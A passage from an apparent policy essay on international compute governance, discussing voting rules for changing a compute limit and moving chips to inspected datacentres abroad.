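The voting rule could depend on the decision. Lowering the limit in an emergency might require the agreement of only a few members, as Scher and colleagues want, because delay could be disastrous. Raising it exposes everyone to more danger, so it should probably require a majority of the states with many chips and a majority of the states with few. The ozone fund's committee uses this kind of double majority to decide how to spend money. Large powers accepted that rule when the sums were small, but they might not accept it for compute, since the United States insisted on much more control over seabed mining.

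Even a generous version of this compromise would disappoint a government that wants computing power under its own control, perhaps for its defence or because it distrusts every foreign host. But the chips could be moved to other countries as long as inspectors could enter the buildings that held them. Of the 16 units that need replacing each year, the parties could install the replacements for four in monitored datacentres in Bloc C, which would then host 20 more units after five years without anyone switching off a working machine. The United States would have to let its companies build abroad, and each host country would have to accept inspections for as long as the datacentre ran.
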